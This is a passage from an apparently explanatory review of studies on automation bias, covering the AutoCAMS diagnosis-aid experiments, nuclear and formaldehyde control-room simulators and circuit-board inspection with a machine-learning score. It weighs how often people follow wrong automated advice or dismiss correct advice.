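| Diagnosis aid | 28.3 seconds | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Advice aid | 28.5 seconds | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Action aid | 20.9 seconds | 5 of 14 (36%) |
| No aid | Slower than all three | 1 of 14 (7%) |

If the aided students had made mistakes at the same rate as the manual group, about three of them would have got this fault wrong. So the aid probably caused most of the 18 errors. If the aid made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

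The manual group's extra practice might explain a small part of the gap, since they had just diagnosed 18 faults by hand while the others had help. But in the first block, when the aided groups had even less practice, they got 81% to 86% of diagnoses right by hand. Many of the 18 participants would presumably have found the right cause if the aid had given no diagnosis.

Manzey and colleagues had expected more errors with more automation, but they conclude that these errors occurred independently of the degree of automation. Their data don't justify so firm a conclusion. The difference between the highest and lowest error rates, 50% and 36%, is only two students, and groups of 14 are too small to reveal anything but a very large effect. A safer conclusion is that even the least automated aid, which only named a cause, misled six people out of 14.

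None of this shows that the students would have been better off without an aid. Over the 19 faults in the three middle blocks, students working by hand sent about 1.7 wrong first repair orders on average, while students with an aid sent about 0.4. These errors are about equally serious in AutoCAMS, so the aid was clearly worth having. In a plant, an aid could do more harm than good if its one wrong diagnosis concerned the one fault that can destroy a reactor.

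According to the log, seven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had left out at least one necessary reading, as one would expect of complacent operators. Surprisingly, the other 11 had opened every reading they needed to recognize that the aid was wrong. On average, the students who followed the aid had completed about as much of the check as those who caught the error.

While the aid was right, the students who would later catch its error and those who would follow it did not differ in how long they spent on each reading. When it was wrong, those who caught the error slowed down sharply. The others kept to their usual pace, which suggests that they had noticed nothing unusual. People probably slow down after noticing that something doesn't fit, so this result doesn't show that slower reading prevents errors. A rule that operators must look at each trend for at least five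 seconds might therefore achieve nothing.

### Three ways to accept the same wrong diagnosis

The following example is based on the nitrogen flow reading from the second experiment. The flow would have been normal if the aid had been right, but it was much lower. The fault names and numbers are invented.

Suppose the cabin pressure reading starts to fall, and the aid names a defective pressure sensor as the cause when a valve in the nitrogen line is actually partly blocked. Both faults would make the pressure reading fall, so an operator needs more than the pressure graph to tell them apart and can use the nitrogen flow meter. If only the sensor were defective, nitrogen would still flow in at the standard rate of, say, 100 units, but with the valve partly blocked, the meter reads 40.

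In an **incomplete check**, the operator opens the pressure graph, sees a drop that fits the aid's diagnosis of a defective sensor, and orders a new sensor. But the drop fits the correct diagnosis equally well, so she cannot tell from the graph which diagnosis is right.

In an **inattentive check**, also called looking-but-not-seeing, the operator opens the flow meter as well. The number 40 is on her screen for up to ten seconds, but she doesn't take it in. She orders a new sensor, and if someone asks her a moment later, she says the flow was normal.

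In **discounted evidence**, the operator sees the flow meter's reading of 40 and knows a defective sensor would not reduce the flow. She orders the sensor anyway, perhaps because she assumes the aid has information she lacks, or that the flow meter is wrong too.

When the aid is wrong, one operator may skip the flow meter, another may check it without taking in the number, and a third may read the number and overrule it. All three order the same useless repair. The click log would identify the first operator, because the flow meter is missing from it, but it would be identical for the other two. To tell them apart, someone has to ask them soon afterward what they saw. Manzey and colleagues designed their second experiment to do this.

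### The second experiment: does an early failure help?

The second experiment had 88 new participants, again engineering students, and used only the action aid. Its purpose was to find out why people follow a wrong diagnosis after a complete check, and how good and bad experiences with an aid affect checking.

Manzey and colleagues thought that two feedback loops might be at work. Each correct diagnosis would raise trust in the aid, which would lead people to check it less. As long as the aid stayed right, checking less would have no bad consequences, so they would check even less. A failure would lower trust and increase checking, and they expected this effect to be stronger.

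To test this, the researchers formed four groups of 22. Two groups saw the aid give five correct diagnoses before the critical wrong one at the end, and two saw it give 20. In each pair, one group had also seen a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Everyone was told to expect five 30-minute blocks, so nobody could guess when the session would end.

*Misuse of automation*, a 2010 conference report by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey on the same experiment, adds detail about the students' preparation. They trained for about four hours on the first day. On the second, they took a 45-minute test in diagnosing faults by hand, and only those who reached a set standard were admitted. As in the first experiment, the researchers told the students that the aid was not perfect and warned them always to check it.

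The table shows how many students in each group followed the wrong diagnosis at the end.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 (27%) | 3 of 22 (14%) | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Earlier failure | 0 of 22 (0%) | 2 of 22 (9%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |
| Both | 6 of 44 (14%) | 5 of 44 (11%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) |

About 20% of the students who had never seen the aid fail followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had. Manzey and colleagues report that chance would produce a difference this large less than 3% of the time, but their test is an approximation that works less well with small counts. An exact test on the same numbers gives about 5%, so the effect is probably real but less certain than it looks. Its size is very uncertain, because two more errors among the students who had seen a failure would have doubled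 that group's error rate.

The number of correct diagnoses beforehand had no detectable effect. Among students who had seen no failure, fewer erred after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, whereas growing carelessness would have led more to err. With 22 students in a group, the true effect could still be an increase of around ten percentage points in the share who erred. Twenty diagnoses in two hours are also a poor substitute for a year in which an aid is right several hundred times. Manzey and colleagues point out that in real work such effects develop over months and years.

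The experiment only partly supports the first of the supposed feedback loops. Trust changed as expected. Students who had seen no failure rated the aid more and more trustworthy on a ten-point scale until it failed at the end, when their ratings dropped below their starting level. Students who saw it fail at the start lost trust at once and regained it slowly, over about 20 correct diagnoses.

In the two groups with 20 correct diagnoses, the students' checking did not change significantly from block to block, even though their trust rose. Students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings as their trust recovered, and the others opened 92.0% as their trust grew. So plant managers will not learn how carefully operators check a system by asking how much they trust it.

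Even among students who had seen no failure, the error rate was also lower than the 36% recorded with the action aid in the first experiment. The groups were small, so the difference may be chance, though the extra day of practice and the skills test may also have helped. In the two earlier AutoCAMS studies that Elin Bahner led, 21% and about 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. These rates vary too much for a single figure to represent how often people follow a wrong aid.

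### What the eleven students had seen

The simulation stopped the moment a student had accepted or rejected the last diagnosis. The researchers then asked which fault the aid had named, which readings the student had used to check it, and how the critical readings related to each other. By comparing the answers with the log, they could sort the 11 errors:

- Six students had left out a necessary reading.
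- Four had opened every necessary reading but could not correctly report what they had seen.
- One had opened every necessary reading and reported the contradiction correctly, but could give no clear reason for following the aid.

Three of the four students who had checked the readings inattentively said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, when it had been much lower. The fourth could not recall how two critical readings related to each other, although he had opened both. Of the 77 students who correctly rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings.

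Psychologists had often explained commission errors partly by supposing that people see contrary evidence but give it too little weight. Only one of 11 students clearly did this. More often, the student either never opened the evidence or opened it but didn't use it in her decision.

How often each of these happens seems to depend heavily on how thoroughly people check in general. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used an earlier version of AutoCAMS with 23 students. The students opened on average only 60% of the readings relevant to a diagnosis, and most of those who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis had checked incompletely.

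| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | Left out a needed reading | Opened every needed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 80% | 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 7 of 18 (39%) | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 6 of 11 (55%) | 5 of 11 (45%) |

In the study by Bahner and colleagues, the students who followed the aid when it was wrong had already been checking less while it was right. They had opened 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% among those who later caught the error, so a supervisor with access to the log could have predicted fairly well who would make the mistake. The log would not have helped in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, because students who missed the error and those who caught it had opened about the same share of the necessary readings and spent about the same time on each until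 the aid failed. Once people open nearly everything, the remaining errors may come mostly from inattention, and the log of clicks may no longer help predict them.

### Did they really not see it?

In all three studies, some people followed a wrong diagnosis after opening all the evidence against it, including 16 students in the two 2012 experiments alone, so this finding is well supported. The explanation that they looked at the evidence without taking it in is less well supported, because it depends much more heavily on four people in one experiment.

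Inattentive checks accounted for four of the 11 errors (36%), but with so few cases, their true share could be anywhere from about 11% to 69%. Discounted evidence accounted for one error, and its true share could be anywhere from almost zero to 41%. Inattentive checks therefore probably happen, but the sample is too small to show much about how common they are compared with knowingly overruling a reading.

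Forgetting is a more serious alternative explanation than chance. The four students may have taken in the flow, given it too little weight, and forgotten it by the time they were questioned. But Reichenbach and colleagues left little time for forgetting, since the program stopped at the decision and the questions followed, and most of the other students had no trouble remembering. If the five students who erred after a complete check had been as forgetful as the 77 who caught the error, the chance that four or more of them would fail to recall the readings would be about one in 29,000.

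But that comparison isn't entirely fair. The 77 had just discovered that the aid was wrong, and anyone would remember the reading that revealed it. A student who noticed nothing special about a reading had less reason to remember it, even if she had understood it at the time. A better comparison, which the researchers didn't make, would have been with students stopped after a *correct* diagnosis and asked about ordinary readings. If many of them couldn't recall those readings either, failing to recall the nitrogen flow would mean much less.

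Three of the students wrongly said that the flow had been at its standard level, as the aid's diagnosis implied, rather than that they couldn't remember it. They may have expected a normal value and thought they saw one. They may also have inferred afterwards that the flow must have been normal because the aid had named this fault. And a student who had knowingly ignored a low flow might prefer to say that it had looked fine. The questionnaire can't separate these possibilities, because it came after the decision.

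Unlike the questionnaire, the timing in the first experiment doesn't depend on students' memory. A student who noticed a contradiction, thought it over and decided to trust the aid should have taken longer than usual, but the students who followed the wrong diagnosis did not take longer. This fits looking without seeing better than it fits forgetting. However, a student could still have noticed the low flow and dismissed it instantly. The timing and questionnaire results also come from different people, so neither can confirm the other case by case.

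Some students may instead have misunderstood the readings. Manzey and colleagues consider this unlikely after so much training, and the manual group's 13 correct diagnoses out of 14 support their view. But at that group's error rate, about three of the 42 aided students would have got the fault wrong anyway, and some of those may be among the 11 who opened everything.

Some of the students may not have looked at the readings they opened. AutoCAMS records clicks but not eye movements, so a reading that a student opened but never looked at would appear the same in the log as one she misread. After 18 correct diagnoses, she might open the flow meter out of habit while already watching for the icon she had to click as fast as possible.

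Looking-but-not-seeing is the most likely explanation for most of these cases, mainly because it accounts for both the unchanged pace in the first experiment and the confident wrong answers in the second. Whatever the explanation, a record of which readings an operator opened cannot prove that the operator verified the alert. A plant that relied on such a record would have classed 16 of the 29 wrong acceptances in these two experiments as properly checked.

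## Do trained operators in realistic control rooms make the same errors?

The students who followed wrong diagnoses in AutoCAMS had about a day's training on an imaginary life-support system. Licensed reactor operators have years of training, work in crews and know how their plants normally behave, so they may well catch errors that students would miss. Two groups of researchers have studied more realistic settings, one using licensed crews in a nuclear simulator and the other using AI recommendations in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Neither reports giving participants deliberately wrong advice, so their results can't show how often trained operators would follow it. The results do bear on whether people lose track of a plant when a machine does more of the work.

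### The lumberjack effect

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), explain the lumberjack effect with the saying "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". DOA stands for degree of automation. As automation does more of a task, people should perform better while it works and worse when it fails. An assistant that identifies a blocked strainer and also starts the standby pump saves the operator more time than one that only identifies the strainer. But if it starts the pump wrongly, she has to find out what it has done, and she may have less situation awareness (knowledge of the system's current state and where it is heading) because she hasn't been operating the pumps.

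The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues, which combined 18 studies that compared different degrees of automation. Each study had to measure performance on the automated task and either performance after an unexpected automation failure or situation awareness before it. The researchers report that more automation was associated with better routine performance and lower workload, but also poorer situation awareness and worse performance after a failure. The studies all date from 2013 or earlier, so they presumably concern conventional automation rather than learned models.

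Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in process plants, doubt that the result applies to real control rooms. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they point out that only four of the 18 studies had participants who weren't students. Those participants were air traffic controllers, airline pilots and two groups of military personnel, one of which did a task outside its expertise. None were plant operators. For these four studies, the meta-analysis gives 12 correlations between the degree of automation and some outcome, and ten are zero.

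Those zeros are weaker evidence than they look. Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each study by degree of automation and by outcome, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. Two conditions got different ranks for an outcome only if they differed significantly, so a study too small to detect a real difference counted as having found none. The four studies give little reason to assume that experts show the lumberjack effect, but they don't rule it out.

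### Licensed crews with an automated procedure

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a test of the effect with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces the whole plant. The data seem to come from a 2002 experiment at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, described in Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. The automation was conventional software.

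Nuclear operators follow written procedures for much of their work, checking and operating equipment in a fixed order. In the experiment, crews tested the plant's pressure relief system with support from a computerised procedure system. Every crew worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing degrees of automation. During the test, a valve failed to close, and the researchers measured how well the crews dealt with it.

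| Outcome | Prediction for more automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Handling of the failure | Worse | No detectable difference |
| Workload | Lower | No detectable difference |
| Situation awareness | Lower | Higher |
| Operators' own ratings of being "out of the loop" | More difficulty | More difficulty |

Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the results contradict the lumberjack effect. Their strongest evidence, the rise in situation awareness, was only borderline significant (*p* = 0.05 in the slides). The slides also give an effect size (partial eta squared) of 0.30, which would mean that the degree of automation accounted for 30% of the relevant variation, but the accompanying test statistic, F(3,63) = 2.68, implies only about 11%. The higher figure apparently describes a straight-line trend across the four conditions rather than the overall difference between them.

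Their slides cover two other relevant experiments. In a French simulator, people worked faster with automated procedures, but the degree of automation had no effect on how they handled failures, their workload or their situation awareness. This is weak evidence about experts because the participants worked alone and could choose not to use the procedure system, and the slides describe them as licensed operators in one place and as mostly engineers in another. Judging by the reported statistics, there were probably no more than about a dozen participants.

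In a 2009 experiment at Halden, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. To find moments when operators had lost track of the plant, the researchers used situation awareness and performance scores, video, interviews, and the judgement of a process expert who pressed a button when he thought a crew was out of the loop. They identified 17 probable cases and 127 in which operators had kept up, but after examining the 17, they concluded that performance had not declined as expected. This is encouraging, since operators were not used to automation that ran the whole plant. However, the experiment varied staffing, displays and the difficulty of the scenarios, not the degree of automation, so it can't show whether operators would have done better with less automation.

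### Did the aid fail, or the plant?

Wickens and colleagues replied that the 2020 study was not a proper test. Three of the four signatories had also worked on the meta-analysis, so they had a stake in the answer, but their main objection is correct. The valve failed while the procedure system kept working. To test the lumberjack effect, the procedure system itself would have had to fail, for example by recommending wrong steps or disappearing from the screen. The equivalent in the cooling-water example is a strainer that really blocks while the AI system works normally. Nobody would expect a working aid to make that fault harder to manage, and a more automated aid might well make it easier.

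The study therefore provides no evidence about commission errors. It may provide some about omission errors, because a crew that had stopped watching the plant could have been slow to notice the valve. But this depends on whether the procedure system itself drew attention to the valve.

Wickens and colleagues also object to how the researchers measured situation awareness. The questionnaire tested whether operators knew which readings were important in the current state of the plant, but not whether they knew what those readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. This is a serious gap for studying automation bias. The AutoCAMS students who opened the nitrogen flow meter and then misreported it knew which reading mattered, so they could have scored as fully aware on a questionnaire like this one while following the wrong diagnosis.

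Jamieson and Skraaning anticipated criticism of the questionnaire and answered that it had detected differences between scenarios and had worked well in another Halden experiment. Those results show that the questionnaire measures something, but not that it would detect when an operator had looked at a number without taking it in.

The study was also small. Wickens and colleagues count eight crews in each condition and ask for evidence that so few could have revealed a difference. In a simple comparison of two conditions, eight crews give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. The study would probably have missed a moderate decline in how crews handled the failure. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that similar experiments in the same laboratory did detect the effects they tested for, but those effects may have been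 larger.

The lumberjack effect also involves a comparison between routine work and failures, but according to the 2020 article, the study had no measure of routine performance. Two years earlier, Jamieson and Skraaning had listed what appears to be the same experiment in a table, with a result for routine performance and none for failures. If the researchers could classify the crews' work either way, routine work and failure must be hard to tell apart in a realistic scenario.

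The operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning gave them little weight because the performance measures showed no such effect. Wickens and colleagues think the ratings deserved more weight because the questions dealt directly with the difficulties at issue. The operators may have noticed a problem too small to show in the scores, or they may have disliked having less to do. Wickens and colleagues conclude that we still don't know whether the lumberjack effect occurs in complex real workplaces, and the evidence supports no stronger conclusion.

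### What counts as an automation failure?

The disagreement over the valve led to a wider one about how to define automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers have defined it too narrowly or too broadly, often without giving reasons. They use three aviation incidents to challenge the narrow definition, and they propose a classification of the ways automation can fail. Fifteen commentaries on the paper followed.

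Several commentators look beyond the software. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, places failures in a system of several people and machines. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, sees limits to the concept of automation failure once the boundaries of the system widen, and recommends working with more than one definition. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) emphasizes what the display shows the crew, because automation can work exactly as designed and still contribute to an accident. van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, complement Skraaning and Jamieson's classification with one based on whether people are relying on practised skills, rules or knowledge.

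For AI alerts, the definition of failure matters less than this exchange might suggest. Suppose the cooling-water flow transmitter drifts, and the model correctly processes the false reading and recommends the standby pump. One engineer could blame the sensor, and another could blame the model for not recognising the drift. Either way, the operator gets the same wrong recommendation, and the same check will expose it. To study commission errors, researchers need a wrong recommendation and evidence that would expose it, whatever they call the cause. The valve experiment had no wrong recommendation under any definition.

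"Degree of automation" is a harder concept to apply. In another of their studies, Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check how process experts had classified six nuclear scenarios as high or low in automation. They counted how many automatic controllers, protections and programmes were active, and for how long, and compared this with the work people did by hand. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any classification. A refinery with hundreds of automatic controllers and a new AI assistant would be just as hard to classify, so a plant manager can't look up how much automation is safe.

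### AI recommendations in a formaldehyde plant

The formaldehyde experiments come closer to the AI systems described in Section 1, but their participants were further from being expert operators. Researchers in Turin and Dublin built a control room around a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. It has six sections and 80 alarms. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, describe the full experiment, in which 92 people each had an hour of training and an hour of trials. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and a few were university staff. They worked in four groups:

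- One group had paper procedures and alarms in no order of importance.
- One group had paper procedures and prioritised alarms.
- One group had prioritised alarms and procedures on the screen.
- One group had all of this and AI recommendations as well.

The researchers compared the last two groups to find out what the AI added. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports 47 participants, although its group sizes, 23 and 25, add up to 48. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reports 48. On average, the participants rated their familiarity with industry at 3 out of 5 and with control rooms at 2 out of 5.

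The AI support had two parts. A probabilistic model, called a dynamic influence diagram, found the fault and chose the actions. This was a more traditional kind of AI, which engineers built from the physical equations of the process and expert knowledge, so it hadn't learned to recognise faults from data. A second model, trained by trial and error in the simulator, only fine-tuned the settings.

The influence diagram detects a fault by looking for readings that don't belong together:

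conflict = log(product of the separate probabilities of the readings / probability of the readings together)

Suppose that automatic control is on 90% of the time and the nitrogen flow is low 10% of the time (the numbers are invented). If the two were unrelated, they would occur together 9% of the time. If the model expects them together only 0.1% of the time, because automatic control normally keeps the flow up, the ratio is 90 and its logarithm is positive, which signals a conflict. The model then looks for a fault that would make the combination likely, such as a failed control valve. For each action the operator could take, it calculates:

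expected utility = sum over possible outcomes of (probability of the outcome × its value)

The diagram recommends the action with the highest expected utility. When the nitrogen controller failed, for example, it recommended manual control with a flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour, and the learned model gave a value of 5.6. If that value had been outside the range, the participant would have seen only the range. This protects the operator against an extreme value from the learned model, but not against a wrong diagnosis, because the diagnosis and the range come from the same diagram.

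### What changed with AI support

The participants dealt with three faults: a failed pressure controller on the methanol tank, a failed nitrogen supply to the same tank, and a failed temperature controller that could let the reactor overheat while many alarms sounded. The table gives average times from Mietkiewicz and colleagues.

| Fault and action | Without AI | With AI | Significant difference? |
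|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure controller: take manual control | 276 s | 107 s | Yes |
| Pressure controller: correct the nitrogen flow | 339 s | 259 s | No |
| Nitrogen supply: take manual control | 267 s | 63 s | Yes |
| Nitrogen supply: switch to the backup | 361 s | 155 s | Yes |
| Temperature controller: take manual control | 190 s | 117 s | No |

People with AI support responded much faster to the two simpler faults, partly because the AI could identify a developing fault before any alarm sounded. The other group had to wait for the alarm or spot the change themselves. An early warning is useful, but the response times don't show that people diagnosed or checked anything faster.

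The benefit was doubtful in the hardest scenario, where overall performance didn't differ between the groups and one result may even favour the group without AI. Mietkiewicz and colleagues report an average "response time" of 680 seconds with AI and 788 without, and seem to treat the shorter time as better. But *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) defines the measure for this scenario as how long the participant kept the reactor temperature under control. If the earlier article used the same definition, the participants with AI lost control sooner on average, though the difference was not significant.

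In the same scenario, Amazu and colleagues found that people with prioritised alarms let the reactor overheat less often than people without them. This was one of 31 comparisons between the two groups, so it could be a chance result. Still, a plant with too many alarms should probably prioritise them before adding AI recommendations.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues write that the AI support reduced workload, but their data don't fully support this. The overall score on a standard workload questionnaire was much the same in both groups (*p* = 0.59), and of its six components, only frustration was significantly lower with AI. The participants with AI also had a somewhat lower heart rate, but the difference was borderline significant on one test and not significant on another.

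More worryingly, participants with AI had lower situation awareness on one of two measures. When the researchers interrupted the scenarios to ask what was happening, what participants planned to do and what they expected to happen next, the group with AI did clearly worse, especially at monitoring the plant. The groups didn't differ when participants rated their own awareness after each scenario. Abbas and colleagues state in their abstract that awareness increased, but they report in their results that it was lower with AI. The eye-tracking data fit the lower figure, since participants with AI looked more at the recommendations and less at the procedures.

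Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that participants relied too much on the AI, while those who worked through the procedures came to understand the situation better. This is plausible and resembles what the lumberjack effect predicts. Alternatively, people who already had a solution may have seen less reason to describe the problem. In either case, people who know less about the state of the plant have less basis for judging the next recommendation.

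### Right advice can't reveal commission errors

None of these articles on the formaldehyde plant reports a deliberately wrong recommendation. Abbas and colleagues treat the AI's settings as optimal and count a participant's distance from them as error, so someone who follows every recommendation without thinking gets a perfect score. If the AI had been wrong, a participant who noticed and chose a better setting would have scored badly.

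The AI sometimes needed a second attempt. When the nitrogen supply failed, its first diagnosis was a control valve fault, which it changed after about ten seconds. When the temperature controller failed, the AI first recommended adjusting the cooling water by hand and, when that didn't solve the problem, recommended calling the supervisor. Neither case can substitute for a planted error, because ten seconds is too short to see whether anyone would have found the mistake unaided, and adjusting the cooling water was a reasonable step that participants without AI were also meant to try.

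The experiments do provide evidence of wrongful dismissal. Amazu and colleagues found that many participants preferred the written procedures to the AI, and that some turned to the AI only when they had no time to follow a procedure. Others tried to follow both, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI. If its advice was as good as the researchers assume, these people rejected correct recommendations. Dismissal doesn't always mean distrust, since one participant who kept to the procedures and failed still gave the AI a high trust score.

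Participants had to click a purple button to accept a recommendation before carrying it out themselves, but they often overlooked the button. The log of acceptances in this set-up was therefore unreliable even as a record of who had accepted the advice.

### What expertise might change

Expertise should help an operator most when the advice is implausible. Someone who has run a unit for ten years may know that its strainers never block in winter, and so doubt a winter alert about a blocked strainer before looking at the readings. She can also check faster, which makes checking worthwhile more often. But a good model's wrong recommendations will usually be plausible, because the model is designed to recommend whatever fits most of the readings.

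The formaldehyde experiments give conflicting hints about how experience affects reliance on the AI. From a few selected participants, Abbas and colleagues conclude that people more familiar with industry tended to prefer the procedures, while those with the least experience preferred the AI. Across the whole sample, however, people more familiar with control rooms used the AI's suggestions more and rated them as more helpful. Neither pattern is strong evidence about licensed operators, because the participants were mostly students describing their own experience.

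Evidence from other occupations is less reassuring. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well as novices, and that practice alone doesn't remove them. Plant operators are therefore unlikely to be immune. But much of that evidence concerns pilots and medical staff, so it can't be used to estimate an error rate for a refinery crew, which has different instruments, different procedures and usually more time.

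Even with better equipment, error rates from realistic simulators may be too low. A licensed crew in a simulator knows that something is about to go wrong and that experts are watching, so it will probably check more carefully than it would on an ordinary night shift.

None of the experiments in this section combined licensed operators, a learned model and a wrong recommendation that the operators could have exposed. Such an experiment would need far more crews than Halden had. If eight crews all caught a wrong recommendation, the true error rate could still be as high as 31%. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 10%, researchers would need 29 crews without a single error. Testing eight crews several times each would not solve this, because a crew that has caught the aid making an error is likely to check it more carefully afterwards.

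## How do factory inspectors and maintenance staff treat AI alerts?

Researchers tested experienced Siemens factory workers who judged circuit boards with help from a machine-learning model that sometimes made mistakes. The workers rarely followed the model's mistakes. Those who saw only its score did more harm by overruling it when it was right than by following it when it was wrong.

### How the task differs from the control room

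Inspectors and maintenance technicians have a different amount of time to respond to alerts than control-room operators do. They can also often look at the part itself, whereas an operator has to infer the state of a reaction from readings. However, they may wait much longer than operators to find out whether an alert was right.

| | Control-room operator | Inspector | Maintenance technician |
|---|---|---|---|
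| Typical time to respond | Minutes | Seconds | Days or weeks |
| Evidence to check against | Other readings, a colleague in the plant | The part or an image of it | Measurements, the opened machine |
| When an error comes to light | Often within hours | At a later test, at the customer's, or never | After weeks, or never if someone has already replaced the part |

Defects are also rare. *Effect of feedback and variation in inspection reliability*, by researchers in Finland, describes flaw inspection as tedious work in which most parts have no flaw but inspectors must stay alert for one. Cymek (2024) explains in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* that people often miss targets they seldom encounter, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. A model that catches most defects leaves even fewer for the person who checks after it to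 find.

### Siemens workers and a quality score

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2021 experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. The 48 workers in the final sample knew the products and averaged almost 14 years of work experience. Each judged 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect such as a missing or wrong component.

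Next to each image, the workers saw a picture of a faultless board and a quality score from 0 to 100 calculated by a machine-learning model. The researchers told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could make mistakes, but not how often. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heat map highlighting the area the model had flagged as possibly defective. Both groups took about five seconds per board.

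| | Score only | Score and heat map | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective boards rejected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Correct predictions overruled | 6.5% | 1.4% | |
| Wrong predictions followed | 13.6% | 3.1% | |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good boards that a worker approved and the share of defective boards that the worker rejected. By this measure, workers who saw only the score did worse than the model would have done alone.

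The model's accuracy implies that it made five mistakes in 200 board images, missing two defects and raising three false alerts. Workers who had only the score made about 13 mistakes each on average, fewer than one of which came from following the model. They each let through about five defective boards, at least four of which the model had flagged, and rejected about eight good boards, nearly all of which the model had passed. Workers with a heat map made about three mistakes each on average.

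Wrongly dismissing alerts was therefore a much bigger problem here than automation bias. A likely reason is that a low score doesn't show where the defect is. A worker who scans a whole board for five seconds and finds nothing wrong may conclude that the model is mistaken. The heat map showed workers where to look. Section 7 discusses whether such explanations also help elsewhere.

The figures for wrong predictions need more caution because they depend on only five images. Workers with only the score appear to have accepted wrong predictions in 15 of 110 cases, and workers with heat maps in four of 130. The experiment also had no group that worked without the model, so nobody can say how many of the 19 wrong acceptances the model caused. A worker who approved a board with a defect that the model had missed might have overlooked the defect anyway.

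The boards were also fairly easy to check by eye. Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. The radiologists followed 42% of wrong predictions when they saw only a score and 49% when they also saw a heat map. Their profession and task were different, but the results suggest that how rarely the Siemens workers followed wrong predictions depended on how easily they could check the boards themselves.

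The researchers excluded two workers who had approved every board. These two had ignored all the low scores, so this wasn't over-reliance, but a real factory can't drop such people from its results. The main findings held when the researchers included them.

Defects were also far more common in the experiment, at 14% of boards, than in normal work. About 90% of the model's alerts were correct. If only 1% of boards were defective, about 35% of the same model's alerts would be correct, and an inspector who already dismisses many correct alerts might well dismiss more. The model would also miss a defect in only about one board in 1,400, so an inspector spending five seconds on each board would have to stay attentive for roughly two hours to catch one missed defect.

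### Boards that a robot has already inspected

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students look for defects that a robot arm had left unmarked. The arm carried a webcam from board to board and appeared to inspect them, but it used no machine learning. The researchers had chosen in advance which defects it would mark.

All participants searched the same 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. Twenty-two worked alone, and 20 received boards that the robot had supposedly checked. The images were blurred except for a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the computer could record how much of each board they had uncovered. The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the session but missed five of 24 in the last quarter.

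People working alone found 4.2 of these five defects on average, while those working after the robot found 3.3. The share of defects overlooked rose from 15% to 34%.

The participants seemed to be making an effort. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each board, took about the same time, and said afterwards that they had worked hard. Cymek and colleagues had expected social loafing, in which people put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone. They suggest that the participants kept up the movements of searching but paid less attention to what they uncovered, much like the looking without seeing in AutoCAMS.

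This explanation is reasonable, but the data don't establish it. The statistical tests compared area and time only for the first three quarters of the session, before the robot missed anything. The area figures are averages over whole boards, so they don't show whether a participant uncovered the spot with the defect. The difference in detection is also less certain than the reported *p* of 0.029 suggests, because that figure seems to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.06.

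The rarity of unmarked defects could explain the result without any loafing. By the last quarter, the people working alone had found dozens of defects themselves. The others had seen just as many, but all of them were marked, so they had never needed to find one and an unmarked defect was new to them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a third group that worked alone on boards where defects were as rare as the unmarked ones.

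The loss seen with the circuit boards did not clearly appear again in a later experiment by Cymek. In that experiment, 57 people searched noisy images for a letter, a task that imitated reading mammograms. Some saw marks that supposedly came from a human colleague and were always correct until the last quarter, when they disappeared. These people found 3.1 of the nine targets in the last quarter, compared with 3.2 for people who worked alone throughout. With only 19 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and people may treat a colleague's marks differently from a robot's.

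Both groups in the later experiment missed about two thirds of the targets. An inspector is therefore a weak safeguard against a model's rare misses, even if she tries as hard as she would alone.

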